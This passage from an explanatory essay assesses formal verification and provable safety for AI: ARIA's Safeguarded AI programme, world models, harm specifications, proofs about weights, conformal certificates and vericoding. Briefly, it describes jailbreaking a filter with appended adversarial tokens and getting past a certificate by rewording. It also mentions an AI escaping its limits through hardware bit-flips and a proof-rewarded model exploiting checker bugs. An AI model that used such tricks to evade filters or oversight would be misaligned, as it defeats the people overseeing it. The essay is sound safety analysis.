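| 3 | Causal models that experts have fully audited | Hand-written formal rules for a few manageable properties |
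| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | Formal logic in which neural networks stand for some human concepts |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Rules that an AI wrote and people audited part by part |
| 6 | | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive safety |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts |

Dalrymple and colleagues compare today's AI testing with early bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later brought failures below 0.4% a decade. De Millo and colleagues had used bridges to argue nearly the opposite, that engineers build reliable things without proving that they will stand. Both are right about bridges. Engineers calculate loads from a theory, then add safety margins and inspections because the theory leaves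 things out. The comparison is a good reason to ask AI developers for numerical safety estimates based on a theory, which is a weaker demand than proof.

### A water tank

Here is how the three components might work for a narrow task, with invented numbers. An AI decides each hour how much water to pump into a town's 1,000-cubic-metre tank, and tries to pump when electricity is cheap.

The world model has three rules. The pump can add between 0 and 100 cubic metres an hour. The town uses between 20 and 80, and the model does not predict where in that range its use will fall. The new level is the old level plus what the pump adds, minus what the town uses. The safety specification requires the tank never to overflow and always to keep at least 200 cubic metres for fighting fires.

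The verifier checks each command before the pump receives it. Suppose the tank holds 250 cubic metres and the AI commands the pump to add only 10 because electricity will be cheaper later. If the town uses 80, the level will fall to 180, so the verifier rejects the command and the pump adds 30, the smallest safe amount. An engineer can also prove that there is always a safe command. Adding 80 or more is safe at 200 cubic metres, adding 20 or less is safe at 1,000, and some amount is safe at every level in between. The proof doesn't depend on how the AI works, so the AI could be a language model of any size.

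This is a control envelope like the one for the car that follows another, but Dalrymple and colleagues add a way to allow for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step, a system proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

A pipe might burst, for example, and drain far more than 80 cubic metres. If the chance of any such surprise is one in a million each hour, the tank has at least a 99.1% chance of staying safe for a year (8,760 hours).

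No proof can establish the one-in-a-million figure. By the 3/p rule, the water company would need 3 million hours of records without a surprise, which would take 342 years with one tank. A company with 342 similar tanks could collect those records in a year. So the proof removes the need to test the AI, but the company still needs evidence about pipes, pumps and customers.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

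Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been trying to put these ideas into practice since 2024 through a £59 million programme, whose first director was David Dalrymple. The original aim was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would let other AI systems act only with mathematical guarantees, and to demonstrate it in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes the nine teams ARIA chose to work on such applications.

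In November 2025, just before applications closed, ARIA cancelled an £18 million award for a non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning for the gatekeeper. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the last four or five leading models had all been more capable than expected. A special team seemed less useful because ordinary models would probably soon have many of the necessary skills. Dalrymple had also already thought it more likely than not that no applicant would be good enough.

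According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency also dropped the second round of funding for physical applications, although existing projects could finish. One project's team interviewed more than 80 people in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. Nora Ammann took over as director and published a new plan in May 2026. Ammann explains in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme, which ends in 2027, now concentrates on tools that let many AI agents write and prove things together, and on applying those tools to cybersecurity.

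The main results so far are foundations. ARIA lists 22 theory projects, 15 of them still active in late 2026. Together they are meant to produce a single dissertation-length definition of languages for world models, specifications and proofs. Eight newer projects share £22 million to find out whether AI can help prove production software and hardware secure. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* describes a further round that offers £2.5 million to £3.5 million to each team that builds a security product. AI will verify each product, and a separate team will then attack it with AI tools.

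ARIA's change of direction is evidence against the idea that companies and governments would soon agree to use a gatekeeper. It doesn't show that a gatekeeper is impossible, because the agency never chose anyone to develop the machine learning for it. ARIA also acknowledged that the plan had rested on the hypothesis that developers might not make dangerous AI openly available, which turned out to be false. A gatekeeper gives no protection against an AI that somebody runs without it. ARIA's choice of software as the first target is also significant, because a program's formal model is much closer to the program itself than a model of a clinical trial is to the trial.

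### Modelling the world

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objected that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. He argued that even with such rules, nobody could collect accurate enough data about the starting conditions to prove much about an AI acting in the real world. Zac Hatfield-Dodds made a similar objection in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*, saying that proposed proofs about effects on the human body would require something like "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

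Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated this objection and gave three answers. One is that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so that a poor model gives a weaker guarantee instead of a false one. This is right in principle, but the guarantee can become too weak to use. If the model has an independent 1% chance of being wrong at each step, its chance of being right for 1,000 steps in a row is about 0.004%. People also have to estimate the uncertainty correctly, and the worst surprises tend to come from possibilities they didn't think to include.

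They also argue that an AI could seriously threaten humanity only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if such an AI is possible, so are sufficiently accurate world models. I don't find this convincing, because an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, while a verifier has to cover every plan the AI might propose. An AI might also predict the world well using a model that no human could audit, and such a model would be at level 1 in the table.

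Their last answer is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model just makes them explicit. This is a good reason to write assumptions down, as it was for safety cases. But proof still depends more on those assumptions than testing does, because a test on a real road includes the rain, the potholes and the other drivers even if nobody has described them.

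An AI could also learn the world model from data. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* discusses several ways to do this, and *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites methods that measure how much a learned, simplified model differs from its environment. These measurements are useful, but they are tests, so they are reliable only for conditions like those in which they were made.

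*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann and colleagues, 2025) replies to Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds. It defends a use of formal methods in which the world model is a sound overapproximation, meaning that it may include things that cannot happen but must include everything that can. The water tank's model is an example, since it allows for any amount of water use between 20 and 80 cubic metres.

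Engineers already have sound overapproximations that are precise enough to be useful for cars that follow one another and for aircraft with simple controls. One critic, commenting under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, therefore went too far in calling it "risible" to claim that people could find them. Another commenter asked the harder question of how anybody would do this for human psychology. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes giving each person a set of possible behaviours and checking safety for all of them. This works for the water tank because the customers can affect it only through their taps, but a chatbot's users can do almost anything after reading a message. A set large enough to be sound would include somebody reading a harmless recipe and then hurting someone, so a verifier using it could never approve the recipe. Justifying a smaller set would require evidence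 about how people behave.

### Specifying harm

The recipe also shows why harm is hard to specify. A specification might require only that the chatbot not cause harm, so that it isn't held responsible for what the cook does next. Theorists have proposed formal definitions of harm and causation, but these compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise, so a verifier would need a model of what the cook would have done without the recipe.

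Dalrymple and colleagues admit that specifying a chatbot that never gives harmful advice is difficult. Whether advice is harmful depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. Developers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes is harmful, but nobody has a reliable way to find out what a black-box model believes.

They propose using simpler requirements that stand in for harm, or several specifications at once. For automated drug research, for example, they suggest a limit on how toxic a proposed molecule may be. But they note that toxicity depends on facts about human cells, which nobody could deduce from physics alone. An engineer could prove that a machine never makes any molecule on a list of known poisons. That proof would be valuable, but it would not rule out a new poison.

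A specification at level 4 uses neural networks to recognise concepts such as "injured". Even if the logic above the network is flawless, the result depends on whether the network recognises injuries, and developers have to test that the way they test a pedestrian detector. So I think the critics are largely right about general-purpose assistants. The reply works for tasks in which a few measurable quantities, such as the liquid level in a tank, capture most of the possible harm.

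### Deployed hardware

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes Ben Goertzel, who doubted that a proof of safety could still hold after the next revision of physics. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that current physics is accurate in familiar conditions, and that the specification can require the system to stay within them. This is a good reply, since none of the faults in seL4 or CompCert involved undiscovered physics.

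Ordinary hardware is a bigger problem. In 2014, Yoongu Kim and colleagues showed that a program could change memory it had no permission to write to, by reading neighbouring memory so rapidly that electrical interference flipped some of the bits. A proof that assumes memory keeps its contents does not rule this out. Such faults rarely happen by accident, but a capable AI trying to escape its limits might look for ways to cause them. Engineers can add known effects to their formal models or choose hardware that prevents them, but finding unknown effects will probably require testing and attacking real machines.

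Someone who receives a proof must also know that it applies to the system being used. A company could prove one version of a program safe and install another, by mistake or deliberately. Ammann lists how to verify this among the programme's unsolved problems.

Part of the argument is about the word "guaranteed". The commenter who used the word "risible" praised the plan to monitor systems in use, but said monitoring would be pointless if anyone really believed in the guarantee. Agustín Martínez Suñé, who now works on ARIA's programme, had pointed out in an earlier discussion that the aim is a known limit on the probability of failure, not a failure rate of zero. Monitoring makes sense given that aim, because it can reveal that the world model is wrong. But people who hear only the word "guaranteed" may expect more, as buyers of the VIPER chip did when they heard "proved".

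*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) raises a more theoretical objection. It extends Gregory Chaitin's result that a formal system of limited size cannot prove that any particular string of symbols is much more complex than the system itself. Similarly, any sound verifier will fail to certify some sufficiently complex cases that are safe, however much computing power it has. This rules out a verifier that recognises every safe system, but it doesn't prevent engineers from building systems that they can verify, which is all that Dalrymple and colleagues need.

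*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) supported more research on quantitative guarantees but concluded that current methods could not give strong assurance about the behaviour of the most advanced systems. Other researchers have narrower aims than proving that an AI's actions are safe for the world.

### Proofs about a model's weights

A proof about a model's weights doesn't need a world model if it concerns only the model's outputs. Jason Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to prove how often a very small transformer gives the right answer. It has one layer and fewer than 10,000 parameters, and its task is to name the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, so a computer can prove the exact accuracy by trying them all. Accuracy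 averaged more than 99.9% over 151 networks trained from different starting weights.

Nobody can try every input to a real language model, so the group looked for shorter proofs. They first worked out that the network pays most attention to the largest number and copies it to the output. They then used this explanation to skip cases. For instance, the numbers that are neither the largest nor in last place interfere most with the correct output when they are all the same. The proof therefore only has to examine inputs with at most three different numbers, which gives around 64³ (262,144) combinations. It guaranteed an accuracy above 95%.

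Even shorter proofs replaced the weights with a simpler version and bounded the error. Their length grew roughly with 64², or 4,096. The best of these guaranteed accuracy of a little over 80%, while the shortest guaranteed only about 30%, although the networks were as accurate as before. Across 102 ways of constructing a proof, shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees. For a given length, proofs based on a better understanding of the network gave stronger guarantees.

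The main obstacle was small errors with no pattern. Suppose an explanation leaves out 1,000 effects, each of which adds or subtracts 1 at random. They mostly cancel, and their total is typically about 32. A proof has to allow for the worst case, in which they all have the same sign and add up to 1,000. The errors from one step also feed into the next.

Later work has extended the method to other small networks. Wilson Wu and colleagues (2024) studied networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects, with 14,400 possible inputs. Their proof ran three times as fast as trying every input, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. Chun Hei Yip and colleagues (2024) found a way to bound the error of a ReLU layer in a network that does modular addition, the arithmetic used on a clock face. These are improvements, but a language model would need a far larger speedup than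 threefold.

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit group, has proposed giving up certainty to avoid this problem. Its researchers look for rules that assume errors are unrelated unless there is reason to think otherwise, so their estimate in the example would be about 32. For an ordinary network, this could be more informative than a proof, but it would be less safe for a network with a backdoor, where somebody has deliberately arranged for many small effects to add up.

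Even a perfect proof of this type would guarantee only a stated accuracy over a stated set of inputs. The task Gross and colleagues studied, naming the largest of four numbers, has a clear right answer, and they counted all inputs equally. To prove how often an assistant gives good medical advice, developers would need a formal definition of good advice and a description of the questions people will ask. At present they can only estimate both from examples.

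### Certificates for language-model outputs

Statistical certificates work within that limit. They treat the language model as a black box and use a theorem to derive a guarantee from test results, as randomised smoothing does. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto (2024) split an answer into separate claims, give each a confidence score and delete those that fall below a cutoff chosen by the statistical method.

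Suppose developers want every remaining claim to be correct in 90% of answers. They collect 99 questions, have people check the claims in the model's answers, and find the lowest confidence cutoff for each question that would have removed all the errors. They sort these 99 cutoffs and use the 90th smallest. If a new question comes from the same source, its own cutoff is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. There is therefore a 90% chance that its cutoff is no higher than the chosen one, in which case the shortened answer contains no errors. This holds for any model, however bad its confidence scores are. With bad scores, the method deletes more claims, and an answer with every claim deleted counts as correct. Mohri and Hashimoto reported guarantees of 80% to 90% while keeping most of the original text.

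The 90% is an average over questions, so the figure could be 99% for easy questions and 50% for questions about rare diseases. It also depends on the people who checked the claims and on the new questions being like the old ones. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) makes the same criticism of statistical guarantees generally. It adds that they can miss rare events and are hard to combine when a larger system includes both AI and ordinary software. The 90% also may not hold when somebody is trying to get a false answer, because they will not pick questions at random from the usual source.

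Another kind of certificate does cover some deliberate attacks. Attackers can sometimes get a harmful request past a filter by adding a string of meaningless tokens to the end. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar et al., 2023) proposes running the filter on the full prompt, then on versions with the last token removed, the last two removed, and so on up to 20. The method blocks the prompt if the filter flags any version. If an attacker adds up to 20 tokens to a harmful request, one of the versions is the original request, so the method blocks the prompt whenever the filter recognises the original as harmful. With the language model Llama 2 as the filter, the method was certain to catch 92% of the harmful requests in the test, and it labelled 94% of harmless ones correctly.

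The step from the original request to the disguised one is proved, but the 92% is a test result for one collection of requests. An attacker can also avoid the guarantee by rewording the request instead of adding to it.

### Proving a model's outputs

Developers can also leave the model unproved and ask it for answers that a simple program can check. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, by Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues, describes transformers trained to find the largest number that divides two others. For 84 and 30 the answer is 6. The model also outputs −1 and 3, because

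84 × (−1) + 30 × 3 = 6.

The checker confirms that this sum is correct and that 6 divides both 84 and 30. Any number that divides both must also divide the left side, which equals 6, so it cannot be larger than 6. The answer is therefore right, even if the network that found it is wrong about most other pairs. A user who tested the network would learn only how often it is right.

The same idea works for software. The model receives a formal specification and must return both a program and a proof that a checker accepts. Tegmark (2025) calls this "vericoding" in *Provably Safe AI* and reports that models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, a language whose tools find many proofs automatically, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. These figures are a year old, and AI agents have since written and proved the whole of lean-zip. A failure here also differs from one in a test of ordinary AI-written code,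 because a correct checker rejects every faulty proof. When the model fails, as it did on 73% of the Lean tasks, the user has to try again or do without the program.

In an earlier talk, also called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described applying this to a neural network's skills. An automatic method analysed a network that had learned to add numbers, wrote a Python program that did the same thing, and proved in Dafny that the program adds any numbers correctly. People can then use the program and discard the network. Tegmark conjectures that people will be able to extract a larger share of a network's knowledge as networks become more intelligent. That is possible for skills with an exact rule, such as addition, but much less likely for recognising a pedestrian, where there may be no short program to extract.

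Users of vericoding still depend on the specification, and have more reason to read it if an AI also wrote it. Ammann similarly says of ARIA's tools that, as AI takes over the proofs, people most need to audit the specifications and assumptions. Users also depend on the checker. Dalrymple is right that a small trusted checker is harder for an AI to cheat than a set of tests, because the AI has to prove correctness for every case. But Monniaux and Boulmé thought bugs in Coq unimportant largely because nobody was likely to exploit one by accident, and a model rewarded for every accepted proof might find such a bug just by trying things. The bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean shows that this is possible. A second, independently written checker would therefore be more valuable here than it was for CompCert.

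*Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) notes that verification is still rare in production systems. Hatfield-Dodds is "broadly a fan" of using AI to write verified software, but says it doesn't replace work on AI safety, and that anyone who built only such tools instead of generally capable AI would lose out to competitors. I think that is right. Most of what people ask a language model for, such as advice or a summary of a meeting, has no specification.

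Proofs can still guarantee limits on what such a model can do. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends proving security properties of the software that AI systems run on, because AI agents may try to exploit weaknesses in it and people cannot watch everything they do. Suppose a company runs an agent on a kernel like seL4 and gives it access to one folder and one email account. A proof can guarantee, under its assumptions, that the agent cannot read or change any other file. Some evidence that this works against determined people comes from a programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. Skilled attackers tried for a long time to break into vehicles that used seL4 and other verified components, including a helicopter, and the components withstood the attacks.

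The guarantee covers only the routes that the company has closed. The agent can still delete everything in its folder, or send a customer a convincing lie from its email account. Whether it will depends on the model, and the company can only test for that. ARIA (2026) claims only that proofs in its own security projects would leave attackers fewer ways in and let defenders concentrate on the rest.
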